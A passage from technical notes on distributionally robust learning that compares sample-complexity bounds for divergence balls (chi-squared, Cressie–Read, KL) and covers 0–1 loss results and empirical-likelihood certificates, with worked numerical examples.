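Duchi and Namkoong derive this for a predictor with d real parameters whose loss changes at a bounded rate as the parameters change. The covering number then grows like a d-th power, and the square root in the bound becomes √(log(2/δ) + 2d log(2n)). With 100 parameters and 10,000 examples, that square root is about 44, compared with 4.7 for a single predictor.

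### Rare large losses

An event that almost never happens under P can be quite likely under some Q in the ball. Suppose a predictor's loss is 1 on an event of probability p under P and 0 otherwise. Every Q in the ball satisfies E_P[L^k] ≤ c^k, where L is the likelihood ratio dQ/dP. If L averages ℓ on the event, the event contributes at least pℓ^k to this expectation, so ℓ is at most c·p^(−1/k) and the event's probability under Q, pℓ, is at most c·p^(1/k*). When k* is 3, this bound is c times the cube root of p.

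With k = 1.5, ρ = 0.5 and an event of probability p = 1/10,000, the ordinary risk is 0.0001. The robust risk, from solving the constraint exactly, is about 0.026, some 260 times larger. A sample of 10,000 examples misses the event about 37% of the time. The empirical robust risk is then 0, because a divergence ball around P_n can only reweight examples in the sample. The resulting error is 0.0001 for the ordinary risk and about 0.026 for the robust risk.

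The event appears exactly once in another 37% of samples, and the estimate is then correct. In 18% of samples it appears twice, which gives an estimate of 0.033. The empirical robust risk averages about 0.019 over all samples, which shows the downward bias.

A cleverer estimator could allow for events absent from the sample, but it would then overestimate the risk whenever no such event exists. Duchi and Namkoong make this precise with a method due to Lucien Le Cam, which reduces estimation to telling two distributions apart. Under the first distribution the loss is always 0. Under the second it is M with probability 1/(4n) and 0 otherwise, so all n losses in a sample are 0 about 78% of the time. With n = 10,000, M = 1 and the same k and ρ as before, the robust risks are 0 and about 0.016. Whatever number an estimator reports for a sample of zeros, it is wrong by at least 0.008 under one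 of the two distributions. For general k and ρ, the argument shows that an error of order M·ρ^(1/k)·n^(−1/k*) is unavoidable once n is large.

This accounts for exponents above 2. The ordinary n^(−1/2) term comes from a different pair of distributions. When the probability of the large loss M exceeds a threshold, which is 1/2 for k = 2 and ρ = 0.5, the ball lets the worst case put all its weight on M. Let the loss be M with probability slightly above the threshold in one distribution and slightly below it in the other. The robust risk is exactly M in the first and falls short of M in the second by an amount proportional to the difference between the two probabilities. Telling the distributions apart takes a number of samples proportional to one over the square of that difference, just as it does to decide which way a nearly fair coin is biased.

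Duchi and Namkoong show that a learner can need a large sample to minimise the robust risk, even if it does not have to estimate the risk's value. Their example uses the loss θx, where the learner picks θ between −M and M. The data x are usually −1 and occasionally a small positive number ε. If ε is just common enough for the worst-case distribution to put all its weight on ε, every positive θ has positive robust risk and the best choice is 0. If ε is slightly rarer, the worst-case mean of x is negative and the best choice is θ = M. A learner that cannot tell which situation holds has robust risk at least Mε/2 above the minimum in one of them. The sample size determines how small ε must be for the two to be indistinguishable. A similar construction gives the n^(−1/k*) rate.

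These lower bounds hold for any function of the sample, so the slow rate comes from the target, not from minimising the empirical robust risk. The same n^(−1/k*) lower bound also holds outside the Cressie–Read family, for any f that grows no faster than t^k for large t, whatever its shape near t = 1. Duchi and Namkoong's upper bound holds only for Cressie–Read divergences, though the capping technique in Li's proof applies to any f that grows faster than linearly.

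The upper and lower bounds scale with the same power of n but agree in little else. At k = 1.5, ρ = 0.5 and n = 10,000, the general lower bound is 0.0012M and the upper bound, as above, is about 20M.

### A fixed distribution can be easier

The rare event in the lower bound has probability 1/(4n), so the hard distribution changes with the sample size. For any fixed distribution, the difficulty disappears once the sample is large enough. For example, if the event has probability 1 in 10,000 and the sample size is a million, the event appears about 100 times, give or take 10. The empirical robust risk is then typically within 3 or 4% of 0.026, an error of about 0.001, which is the ordinary 1/√n.

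Duchi and Namkoong prove a general version. For a fixed P, the parameters learned by minimising the empirical robust risk are asymptotically normal around the best ones, with errors of order 1/√n, even when k is below 2. The theorem needs a smooth loss, a unique optimum (including unique dual variables) and enough finite moments. Because it is asymptotic, it gives no sample size at which the normal approximation becomes accurate. The worst-case rate is the relevant one for a learner who doubts that rare high-loss events are well represented in the data, because such doubts are usually the reason for using a robust method.

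Some problems allow rates faster than 1/√n. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) studies rules for assigning treatments, learned from past records. Under a margin condition, which limits how often the better treatment is only slightly better, it obtains a rate faster than 1/√n for KL balls of any radius and for chi-squared balls with radius below a threshold. It leaves open whether a fast rate is possible for large chi-squared balls or for CVaR.

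### Rademacher complexity instead of covering numbers

The sup norm is such a demanding way to measure distance between predictors that the uniform bound above can give no guarantee even for one of the easiest classes to learn. Suppose the inputs are real numbers and each classifier answers "yes" on an interval and "no" outside it. Any two different intervals disagree at some point, and there their 0–1 losses differ by 1. No finite set of intervals therefore comes within 1/4 of all the others in the sup norm, so the covering number is infinite, and so is the bound.

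Zhou and Liu (2026), in *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning*, use this example to motivate a different bound. They form the class of functions (ℓ(h, z) − η)_+^k*, with h in H and η in the bounded range that the dual needs, and call its Rademacher complexity R_n. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robust excess risk of ĥ is at most

2c · R_n^(1/k*) + 3(c²M/(c − 1)) · (log(2/δ)/(2n))^(1/(2k*)).

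R_n is usually of order 1/√n, which makes both terms of order n^(−1/(2k*)). At n = 10,000, this rate is 0.1 for k = 2, 0.22 for k = 1.5 and 0.40 for k = 1.25. The covering-number rate is better for every k. The second term does not involve H, so the bound has the same slow rate even for a class with a single member.

The bound becomes loose where the proof takes a root. The proof controls the average of (ℓ − η)_+^k* to within about n^(−1/2), then uses the fact that the k*-th roots of two numbers differ by at most the k*-th root of their difference. That inequality is sharp only when one of the numbers is 0. But an average near 0 has a sampling error much smaller than n^(−1/2), so the proof combines two worst cases that cannot happen together. In the rare-event example, the observed frequency is typically off by 0.0001, whose cube root is 0.046, but the proof allows for an error of 0.01, whose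 cube root is 0.22. Aigner-Horev and colleagues identify the same cause, and for 0–1 loss they recover the faster rate by tracking how the sampling error shrinks with the error probability.

Zhou and Liu apply their theorem in three settings:

- linear classifiers with hinge loss, where the complexity constant grows like √d in the number of inputs d;
- least-squares regression in a Gaussian kernel space, a large class of smooth functions;
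- networks with one hidden layer of m units, where the constant grows like m^(3/2)·√d.

The kernel bound contains the factor (32 + 2560·d·r²/σ²)^((d+1)/2), where d is the input dimension, r the largest input norm and σ the kernel width. For d = 10 and r = σ, this factor is about 10^24, so the bound is uninformative at any realistic sample size. The exponent on the complexity constant is also inconsistent, since it is 1/(2k*) in the corollaries but 1/k* in the theorem.

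All three calculations bound the Rademacher complexity through sup-norm covering numbers, so they don't apply to the classes that motivated the paper. The interval example also violates the theorem's stated assumptions of a bounded example space and upper semicontinuous losses (at a jump, the loss takes the higher value). The real line is unbounded, and at the end of a closed interval the loss on a "yes" example takes the lower value.

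The theorem also gives a dimension-free bound for linear predictors with bounded weights and inputs. Their Rademacher complexity is of order 1/√n in any dimension. Because the losses are bounded, a standard contraction lemma, which Zhou and Liu quote, shows that taking the k*-th power leaves this order unchanged. The excess-risk bound is then of order n^(−1/(2k*)). The covering-number bound is of order √d·n^(−1/k*) for k up to 2, which is smaller only if n exceeds d^k*. With d = 1,000 and k = 2, that takes a million examples, so the dimension-free bound can be better in high dimensions despite its slower rate in n.

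The paper also bounds the ordinary risk of the robust learner. If the best predictor in the class has ordinary risk r, the bound is c·M^(1/k)·r^(1/k*) even with unlimited data. For k = 2, ρ = 0.5, M = 1 and r = 0.01 this is 0.14, so the learner is guaranteed only an average loss of at most 14% when the best predictor's is 1%.

In simulations with linear classifiers, Gaussian inputs and 10% of labels flipped, Zhou and Liu find that the test loss falls faster with n when k is larger, though a larger k does worse at small n. The generalisation gap grows as d rises to 20 and shrinks under an ℓ2 penalty on the weights. These trends fit the theory, but they can't confirm the exponent 1/(2k*), because the faster covering-number rate also improves with k up to 2, and because each simulation uses one fixed distribution, for which the asymptotic theory predicts an eventual rate of 1/√n. The theorem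 also doesn't cover Gaussian inputs, since they are unbounded.

### Small radii and many parameters

The constants in Zhou and Liu's bound and in Duchi and Namkoong's go to infinity as ρ goes to 0, in both cases because of the long range of thresholds in the proof. The rare-event lower bound, by contrast, contains ρ^(1/k) and also goes to 0. For 0–1 loss, Aigner-Horev and colleagues obtain bounds that reduce to the classical ones at ρ = 0.

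It is less clear how the required sample size depends on dimension. For k up to 2, the covering-number bound guarantees robust excess risk ε with about d^(k*/2)/ε^k* examples. Doubling the number of parameters therefore doubles the sample size at k = 2, but multiplies it by 2.8 at k = 1.5 and by 5.7 at k = 1.25. The lower bounds don't show whether this growth is necessary, because they use a single real parameter. Duchi and Namkoong list the right dependence on dimension as an open problem. For 0–1 loss, Aigner-Horev and colleagues show that the required sample size grows in proportion to the VC dimension, up to logarithmic factors, for every k above 1. This suggests that the factor d^(k*/2) is another artifact of the proof, but nobody has shown this for general bounded losses.

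### Unbounded losses

Squared error and log loss have no upper limit M, so their robust risk may be infinite. The dual formula is finite only if the loss has a finite k*-th moment. According to *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025), if the probability of a loss above x falls like x^(−γ), a ball of order k around that distribution contains others whose tails fall with an exponent arbitrarily close to γ/k*. With γ = 4 and k = 1.5, some distributions in the ball have an exponent near 1.33, so their mean is finite and their variance infinite. With γ = 2.5, the exponent can be near 0.83, and the worst-case mean is infinite.

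An infinite robust risk cannot be seen directly from the sample. The empirical robust risk never exceeds the largest training loss, so it is always finite. When the true value is infinite, the empirical value keeps growing as data arrive.

Duchi and Namkoong show that the empirical robust risk of a fixed predictor converges to the true one if the k*-th moment is finite, but they give no rate under this condition. Their 1/√n limit theorem needs a finite moment of order 2k*, which is the fourth moment for k = 2, the sixth for k = 1.5 and the tenth for k = 1.25. If the highest finite moment has order γ between k* and 2k*, convergence is slower, and standard limit theory for heavy-tailed averages suggests an error of order n^(−(1−k*/γ)). For γ = 4 and k = 1.5 this is n^(−1/4), or 0.1 at 10,000 examples.

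Duchi and Namkoong left finite-sample bounds for unbounded losses to future work, even when the tails are sub-Gaussian or sub-exponential. *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization* (2025) analyses KL balls with heavy-tailed data and finds that they behave better than a variance penalty, but the balls it studies protect against sampling error, not against a shift of fixed size.

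## Classification error under divergence balls

With 0–1 loss, the robust risk of a classifier over a divergence ball depends only on the classifier's probability of error. This allows sharper learning rates than the theory for general bounded losses provides. It also means that robust training on the 0–1 loss gives the same classifier as ordinary training.

### From the error rate to the worst-case error

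Let A be the set of examples that a classifier gets wrong, and let p = P(A) be its ordinary risk. Its robust risk is the largest value of Q(A) over all Q in the ball.

Let Q be any distribution in the ball, with likelihood ratio L with respect to P, and let A be the set where the classifier errs. Replacing L by its average under P, separately on A and outside A, keeps the total probability at 1 and leaves the probability of A unchanged. The result is therefore a distribution with the same classification error as Q. It is also in the ball because f is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the averaging cannot raise E_P[f(L)].

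The search for the worst case can therefore ignore every distribution except those that reweight all the errors equally and all the correct answers equally. Such a distribution is determined by the error q that it produces, because its likelihood ratio must be q/p on A and (1 − q)/(1 − p) elsewhere. For p strictly between 0 and 1, the worst-case error is therefore

w(p) = the largest q in [p, 1] with p·f(q/p) + (1 − p)·f((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ ρ,

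with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. Aigner-Horev and colleagues trace this reduction to work on chance constraints, which cap the probability of a bad event.

For the chi-squared divergence, the constraint simplifies to (q − p)²/(2p(1 − p)) ≤ ρ, so

w(p) = p + √(2ρp(1 − p)) for p below 1/(1 + 2ρ), and w(p) = 1 from there on.

With ρ = 0.5, an error of 1% becomes a worst-case error of about 10.9%, an error of 10% becomes 40%, and any error of at least 50% becomes 100%. For the earlier four-point example, where p = 0.25, the formula gives 0.683, the same value as the dual.

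### ERM already minimises the empirical robust risk

The worst-case error w never decreases as the ordinary error rises, so the classifier with the fewest errors on the sample also has the smallest empirical robust risk. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved this for f-divergence balls in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, for both the true and the empirical risks. The only exception is when even the best classifier in the class has an empirical robust risk of 1. Every classifier then has the same robust risk, while ERM still selects one with the fewest errors. Hu and colleagues add that tuning a regularisation parameter by the worst-case 0–1 error selects the setting with the lowest ordinary error.

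The hospital example shows why this is disappointing. The earlier classifier errs on 7.5% of records and does much worse on rural patients. A second classifier that errs on 8% of city and rural records alike has a worst-case error of 17.1% over the same chi-squared ball, against 16.3% for the first, so the robust criterion selects the first. But if the rural share doubles, the first errs on 10% of records and the second still on 8%. The second is better whenever the rural share exceeds 12%. The worst case over the ball does not reflect this, because reweighting the misclassified records directly always raises the error more than changing the rural share does.

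Hu and colleagues attribute the problem to both the loss and a divergence ball that is too flexible, and propose limiting the uncertainty set to shifts with a known structure.

In practice learners minimise a smooth surrogate, such as the logistic loss, because the 0–1 loss is hard to optimise. Hu and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the predictor, robust training with a standard surrogate leads to the classifier that is optimal for the training distribution. For limited classes and finite data, they show that any stationary point of robust training (a point where the gradient vanishes) is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, which reacts more strongly to badly misclassified examples. They conclude that the steeper loss does more harm than good because it is sensitive to outliers. The finite-data result does not establish this, because a steeper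 surrogate can select a different classifier from a restricted class, and the theorem does not determine whether that classifier does better or worse after a shift.

### Small errors need finer estimates

Even if robustness does not change which classifier minimises the training objective, it can change how much data the learner needs. To estimate the robust risk w(p) to within ε, the learner needs a more precise estimate of p where w is steeper, and w is very steep near zero. For the chi-squared divergence with ρ = 0.5, the slope of w is 1.6 at p = 0.25, 5.9 at p = 0.01 and about 51 at p = 0.0001.

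Let p̂ be the error rate on the sample and Δ = |p − p̂|. Aigner-Horev and colleagues prove that for every Cressie–Read divergence with k > 1,

|w(p) − w(p̂)| ≤ C_k · Δ · (1 + (ρ / max(p, Δ))^(1/k)),

where C_k depends only on k, and error rates beyond the point where w reaches 1 count as equal to that point. The bound behaves in two ways. When p is smaller than Δ, the robust part is ρ^(1/k)·Δ^(1−1/k), which is much larger than Δ. When p exceeds Δ, the robust part is Δ·(ρ/p)^(1/k), which is proportional to Δ. For example, with chi-squared and ρ = 0.5, mistaking an error of 0.001 for 0 changes the worst-case error by 0.033. Mistaking 0.101 for 0.1 changes it by only 0.0023.

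Small error rates are also easier to estimate, which works in the learner's favour. The count of errors on n examples has a standard deviation of about √(np), so p̂ is typically off by about √(p/n). A classical bound extends this to every classifier in a class of VC dimension d at once. With probability at least 1 − δ,

Δ ≤ C(√(pΓ/n) + Γ/n), where Γ = d·log(2en/d) + log(8/δ).

The uncertainty in the robust risk is therefore roughly the slope, of order (ρ/p)^(1/k), times the sampling error, of order √(p/n). It scales with p as p^(1/2−1/k). At k = 2 the exponent is zero, so the uncertainty is about the same for small and moderate error rates. When k is below 2, the slope grows faster than the sampling error shrinks as p falls, so the uncertainty is largest for rare errors. When k is above 2, it is largest at moderate error rates. The table gives the slope times one standard deviation for a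 million examples and ρ = 0.5.

| k | True error 1 in 100,000 | True error 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.00125 | 0.00067 |
| 2 | 0.00050 | 0.00070 |
| 3 | 0.00014 | 0.00069 |

### How many examples a class of VC dimension d needs

The required sample size depends on whether some classifier in H is assumed to make no errors under P. The case with this assumption is called realisable, and the case without it is called agnostic.

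In the realisable case, the learned classifier makes no errors on the sample, so its true error is at most of order d/n, up to a logarithm. Putting this through the map gives a robust risk of order d/n + ρ^(1/k)·(d/n)^(1/k*). Setting this equal to ε and solving for n gives

n of order (1/ε + ρ^(1/(k−1))/ε^k*) · (d + log(1/δ)).

In the agnostic case, the largest uncertainty occurs either at error rates near d/n or at error rates near the point where w reaches 1, and the larger of the two determines the result:

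n of order max(1/ε², ρ^(1/(k−1))/ε^max(k*, 2)) · (d + log(1/δ)).

The powers of 1/ε for a fixed positive radius are as follows.

| | Realisable | Agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| No robustness | 1 | 2 |
| k = 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| k = 2 | 2 | 2 |
| k = 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| k = 1.25 | 5 | 5 |

In ordinary learning, having a perfect classifier in the class reduces the number of samples needed for excess error ε from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε. This advantage disappears for k up to 2, because the learner must rule out very rare errors whether or not a perfect classifier exists.

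ERM attains both rates up to logarithmic factors. In the realisable case, a learner due to Steve Hanneke removes the logarithmic factor by taking a majority vote of several classifiers, which may produce a classifier outside H. Aigner-Horev and colleagues show that for some classes, no learner restricted to H can avoid this factor.

The sample sizes are finite for any class of finite VC dimension. This includes the interval classifiers, which have VC dimension 2 but an infinite covering number, so the bound of Duchi and Namkoong gives no finite sample size for them. For chi-squared, the agnostic rate also improves on the Rademacher bound of Zhou and Liu, which requires about 1/ε⁴ examples.

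### A worked case

If k = 2, ρ = 0.5, ε = 0.05 and H contains a perfect classifier, the learner needs a classifier whose worst-case error w(p) is at most 5%, where p is its ordinary error. Solving p + √(p(1 − p)) = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.0023, so the ordinary error must be at most 0.23%, about 22 times smaller than the 5% target.

A classifier with true error above α makes no mistakes on n examples with probability at most e^(−αn). Summing this bound over a class of 1,000 classifiers shows that ln(1000/0.05)/α examples are enough for 95% confidence that any classifier with no mistakes on them has true error at most α. That is about 200 examples for an ordinary error of 5% and about 4,300 for a worst-case error of 5%, which requires α to be about 0.23%.

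When no classifier is perfect, much less extra data is needed. The standard error of an observed error rate is at most 0.5/√n, the value at p = 0.5. For the worst-case error, the slope of w times the standard error is at most √(1 + 2ρ) · 0.5/√n, which is 0.71/√n here, reached at p ≈ 0.15. When n is large, estimating the robust risk of a single classifier to a given accuracy therefore takes about 1 + 2ρ = 2 times as much data as estimating its ordinary risk. This agrees with the theorem, where the radius contributes a factor of order 1 + ρ at k = 2.

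### Comparison with the earlier chi-squared bounds

Zhou and Liu (2023) began the study of this problem for VC classes in *Sample Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning under chi-square divergence*. They showed that finite VC dimension is sufficient for robust learning at any radius, and necessary when the radius is below a constant. Their upper and lower bounds left a gap in both the realizable and agnostic cases. Aigner-Horev and colleagues closed it, up to logarithmic factors in the agnostic case.

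| k = 2, fixed ρ | Realisable | Agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, 2023 | d/ε | d/ε² |
| Upper bound, 2023 | d/ε² | d/ε⁴ |
| Settled rate, 2026 | d/ε² | d/ε² |

The older upper bound was tight in the realisable case, and the older lower bound was tight in the agnostic case. At ε = 0.05, the older agnostic bounds differ by a factor of 400, since the lower bound's 1/ε² is 400 and the upper bound's 1/ε⁴ is 160,000.

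Aigner-Horev and colleagues attribute the excess to the same kind of looseness as in the Rademacher bound. The older upper bounds are consistent with treating the map as a square root everywhere. A sampling error of order √(d/n) arises only at moderate p, and taking its square root gives (d/n)^(1/4), and hence 1/ε⁴.

### Lower bounds and small radii

In the realisable case the lower bound follows from the map. Any learner that brings the robust risk below ε also brings the ordinary error below α, where w(α) = ε. By classical theory, this requires at least a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/α examples, and 1/α has the same order as the factor in the upper bound.

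For the agnostic case, Aigner-Horev and colleagues take a shattered set (one that H can label in every possible way) and place d − 1 of its points on a region whose total probability is the error rate at which w first reaches 1. For k = 2 and ρ = 0.5, that probability is one half. Each point's label is a slightly biased coin flip, and the learner has to work out the direction of every bias. Even the best classifier errs on a quarter to a half of the region, and at such error rates each extra mistake still raises the robust risk. The construction works for any learner and any radius, so it also shows that finite VC dimension is necessary at every radius. Zhou and Liu had proved this only for small radii.

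As ρ goes to 0, both sample sizes return to their classical values. In the realisable case with k = 2, the factor is (1/ε)(1 + ρ/ε), so robustness changes the order of the sample size only once ρ exceeds ε. At ε = 0.05 and ρ = 0.005, the factor is 22, compared with 20 for ordinary learning. In the agnostic case with k = 1.5, the order changes only once ρ exceeds about √ε, or 0.22 at ε = 0.05. The explicit map avoids the dual thresholds that make Duchi and Namkoong's bound diverge as ρ goes to 0.

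The theorems are stated up to constants that depend on k, so they do not give usable sample sizes. These constants also grow without bound as k approaches 1. For example, the bound on the slope of w contains the constant 1 + (2k)^(1/(k−1)), which is 10 at k = 1.5 and about 2,700 at k = 1.1. The KL case, k = 1, therefore needs separate treatment.

### KL balls and events too rare to sample

For a KL ball, the worst-case error q solves

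q·log(q/p) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = ρ,

as long as p is below e^(−ρ). When p is small, log(1/p) is the only large quantity in the equation, so Aigner-Horev and colleagues conclude that w(p) is approximately ρ/log(1/p). This goes to 0 as p does, but more slowly than any power of p. The table gives the ordinary error that produces each worst-case error at ρ = 0.5.

| Worst-case error | Ordinary error, chi-squared | Ordinary error, KL |
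|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0085 | 0.00026 |
| 0.05 | 0.0023 | 0.00000086 |
| 0.02 | 0.00038 | 1 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 0.01 | 0.000098 | 7 × 10⁻²⁵ |

An event with probability near 9 in 10 million can have probability 5% under some distribution in the KL ball. A sample of 100,000 examples has more than a 90% chance of not containing it. The approximation ρ/log(1/p) gives 3.6% instead of 5%, so it is rough even at probabilities this small.

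The number of examples a learner needs depends on how fast the divergence's f grows. For a rare event of probability p to reach worst-case probability ε, the likelihood ratio on it must be t = ε/p, which uses about p·f(t) = ε·f(t)/t of the radius ρ. The ball therefore allows likelihood ratios up to the t at which f(t)/t = ρ/ε, and a learner needs about t/ε examples to see the rarest event whose worst-case probability can reach ε. For chi-squared, f(t)/t is about t/2, which gives t ≈ 2ρ/ε and a sample size of order ρ/ε². For KL, f(t)/t is about log t − 1, which gives t ≈ e^(1+ρ/ε).

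Li builds a general theory on this growth rate for one fixed random variable with values in [−M, M]. If f(t)/t increases without limit, the empirical robust risk converges to the true one at a rate that does not depend on P. For KL, a sample of order M²·exp(4ρM/ε)/ε², up to logarithms, is enough for accuracy ε. Li also proves a lower bound for every estimator, which for KL grows like exp(ρM/(4ε)) at the same accuracy. Li describes the two bounds as matching in their exponential dependence, but the constants in the exponents differ by a factor of 16. With ρ = 0.5, M = 1 and ε = 0.05, the exponents are 40 and 2.5.

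If f(t)/t levels off instead, as it does for total variation distance, where f(t) = |t − 1|, no sample size is enough for every P. An event of probability p > 0 then has worst-case probability p + ρ/2, however small p is. With ρ = 0.1, an event of probability one in a billion becomes a 5% event, but an event of probability zero remains impossible. However large the sample, some possible events are too rare to distinguish reliably from impossible ones. Li proves the same result for the Hellinger distance and for all Cressie–Read divergences with k < 1. The difficulty comes from the condition Q ≪ P. If the set may also give weight to events that P rules out, as the usual definition of total variation allows, the impossible event also has a worst-case probability of 5%, and some sample size is again enough for every P.

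### Does this settle the learning question for KL?

Aigner-Horev and colleagues list the learning rates for KL balls as an open problem and suggest that the rates may not be polynomial in 1/ε. Li's theorems do not settle this, because they concern estimating the robust risk of one variable, and Li leaves the choice among many predictors to future work. Estimation can also be much harder than learning. If H contains a single classifier, a learner needs no data to choose it, yet estimating its robust risk over a KL ball can take exponentially many examples.

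The realisable half of the question, however, follows from an argument that Aigner-Horev and colleagues already use for k > 1. The KL map is also strictly increasing until it reaches 1, so a robust risk of at most ε is equivalent to an ordinary error of at most α, where w(α) = ε and α is close to ε·e^(−1−ρ/ε). The classical theory of realisable learning gives a sample size of order (d + log(1/δ))/α, which is exponential in ρ/ε. With ρ = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, 1/α is about 1.2 million, compared with 438 for chi-squared and 20 without robustness. For the class of 1,000 classifiers, the elementary argument gives a sample size of about 11.6 million, compared with 4,300 for chi-squared.

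A similar argument gives upper and lower bounds for the agnostic case. KL divergence is jointly convex, so w is concave. Since w(0) = 0, raising a classifier's error by η raises its worst-case error by at most w(η). An ordinary agnostic learner with accuracy α therefore has robust excess risk of at most ε, and it needs order (d + log(1/δ))/α² examples. The realisable lower bound still applies, so for fixed d and δ the agnostic sample size for KL lies between order 1/α and order 1/α². It is exponential in 1/ε, but this argument determines the exponent only to within a factor of 2.

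## Divergence balls that shrink as the sample grows

A learner who will use the predictor under P itself needs protection only against sampling error. The usual choice is a divergence ball around P_n of radius ρ/n, with ρ constant, and the aim is a low ordinary risk and an upper bound that certifies it. The ball never contains a continuous P, so the bound can't be justified by arguing that the ball covers P. The worst-case risk over the ball still bounds the true risk with approximately the probability the learner chooses.

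### The ball has to reach one number

For a predictor h fixed in advance, the certificate holds if the ball contains a reweighting of the sample whose mean loss is at least the true risk R(P, h). The reweighting need not resemble P in any other way. For example, if 1,000 losses average 0.30 and the true risk is 0.31, slightly larger weights on the high losses raise the average to 0.31.

Lam (2016), in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, measured how conservative the bounds become when the ball is required to contain P. The simulation estimates a newsvendor's expected loss from 30 observations of demand, where demand takes k possible values. With the radius that makes the ball contain P 95% of the time, the interval between the best and worst case contained the true expected loss in 99.6% of runs at k = 5, and in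 all 1,000 runs at k = 10 and above. That radius uses a chi-squared quantile with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Lam argues that the degrees of freedom should equal the number of quantities being estimated, which here is one. With one degree of freedom, coverage was between 94% and 96%, although the smaller ball contains P much less than 95% of the time. For continuous demand, where the ball never contains P, coverage was 91.9% with 20 observations and 94.4% with 80.

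### The worst case is a variance penalty

For the chi-squared divergence the worst case has a simple closed form, which Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, an earlier paper than their work on fixed radii, derive in a few lines. Let z_1, …, z_n be the losses on the sample, with mean z̄ and standard deviation s. Write the weights as p_i = 1/n + u_i. The weights sum to 1, so the u_i sum to 0, and the ball of radius ρ/n becomes the condition Σ u_i² ≤ 2ρ/n². The reweighted mean is

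Σ p_i z_i = z̄ + Σ u_i (z_i − z̄) ≤ z̄ + √(2ρ/n) · s,

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Equality requires u_i to be proportional to z_i − z̄, which gives the weights

n p_i = 1 + √(2ρ/n) · (z_i − z̄)/s.

These weights are valid only if none is negative, which requires √(2ρ/n) times the distance from the mean to the smallest loss to be at most s. When this condition fails, the true worst case is below the formula's value by at most 2Mρ/n, where M is the range of the losses. Apart from this gap, the empirical robust risk is the average loss plus a multiple of its standard error.

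For n = 1,000 losses between 0 and 1, with mean 0.30 and standard deviation 0.40, a one-sided 95% bound adds 1.645 standard errors to the mean, so √(2ρ) = 1.645 and ρ = 1.35. The margin is 1.645 × 0.40/√1,000 ≈ 0.021, and the certificate is that the true risk is at most 0.321. The worst-case weights are 0.96/n on an example with loss 0 and 1.09/n on one with loss 1, so the condition on the weights holds, and it would still hold for a radius 650 times larger.

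If the data took 100 possible values, a ball would need radius 123.2/(2n) to contain P with 95% probability, and the margin would be 0.14, nearly seven times as large.

### Empirical likelihood sets the radius

The calibration comes from empirical likelihood, which Art Owen introduced in 1988. For a candidate mean μ, the method finds the reweighting of the sample that has mean μ and the smallest divergence from equal weights. Owen showed that, at the true mean, 2n times this divergence approaches a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, for any P with finite, positive variance. With this calibration, the means of the distributions in the ball form a confidence interval. The interval's width already scales with the spread of the sample, so the variance does not have to be estimated.

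Owen measured closeness by −(1/n) Σ log(n p_i). Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, extended the result to every f-divergence that is smooth near t = 1, and from a mean to the smallest risk in a class. To leading order all these divergences give the same margin, a multiple of s/√n. For a one-sided bound at level 1 − α, they set 2ρ to the 1 − 2α quantile of the chi-squared distribution, which at 95% is 2.71 and gives the ρ above. (They normalise f so that their ρ is twice the one here.)

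The method assumes independent data. Duchi and colleagues show that, for a Markov chain that mixes fast enough, the limiting coverage is the same as for independent data with ρ multiplied by the ratio of the variance of a single loss to the long-run variance of the average. If correlation between successive examples doubles the long-run variance, a nominal 95% two-sided interval covers the truth about 83% of the time.

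The guarantee is also asymptotic, so it can fail when the sample is small and errors are rare. A classifier with a true error of 1% makes no mistakes on 100 examples about 37% of the time. The sample standard deviation is then 0, so the margin is 0 and the nominal 95% upper bound on the risk is 0.

### Certificates for a whole class

The learner picks ĥ after seeing the losses, so it can overfit again. Duchi and colleagues' result on the smallest risk assumes a unique best predictor, and coverage drops if there are ties. Suppose twenty predictors share the lowest risk, their losses are uncorrelated, and each robust risk is at least the true risk with probability 0.95. The smallest of the twenty robust risks is at least the true minimum only if all of them are, which has probability 0.95^20, or about 36%.

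Lam repairs this by enlarging the radius, setting it from the 95% quantile of the largest squared standardised error over the class. Each predictor's squared error behaves like the square of a normal variable, and the correlations between different predictors' errors can be estimated from the sample. For the twenty uncorrelated predictors, the two-sided margin rises from 1.96 to 3.02 standard errors, or from 0.025 to 0.038 in the example above. If the predictors were nearly identical, it would hardly rise. The theorem requires the losses of every predictor to vary by more than some fixed amount and the class to be Donsker, which means roughly that the central limit theorem holds for all predictors at once. The certificate therefore depends on H, unlike one that rests on coverage of P.

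Duchi and Namkoong prove a version for finite samples. If N is the covering number of the class and ρ ≥ 9t, then with probability at least about 1 − 6N·e^(−t), every predictor satisfies

R(P, h) ≤ empirical robust risk + (11/3) · Mρ/n,

apart from a term for the scale of the covering. The constants are demanding. For 1,000 predictors and 95% confidence, t is 11.7 and ρ must be at least 105. With 1,000 examples and a standard deviation of 0.40, the variance penalty is then 0.18 and the remainder 0.39, which makes the certificate almost worthless. At 100,000 examples they fall to 0.018 and 0.004.

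### Which argument the empirical distribution takes

The choice of divergence hardly affects a 95% bound, but it matters a great deal when the failure probability must be tiny. The KL balls in the earlier sections limit KL(Q‖P_n), so every Q in them is a reweighting of the sample. KL divergence is not symmetric, and the reversed ball, which limits KL(P_n‖Q), lets Q put some probability outside the sample as long as every sample point keeps positive probability.

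If a classifier makes no mistakes on 100 examples, its worst-case error over the usual ball is 0 at every radius. The reversed ball of radius r instead lets a distribution put probability q on unseen mistakes whenever −log(1 − q) ≤ r, so the worst-case error is 1 − e^(−r). With r = log(20)/100 this is 2.95%, exactly the classical 95% upper confidence limit after zero errors in 100 trials.

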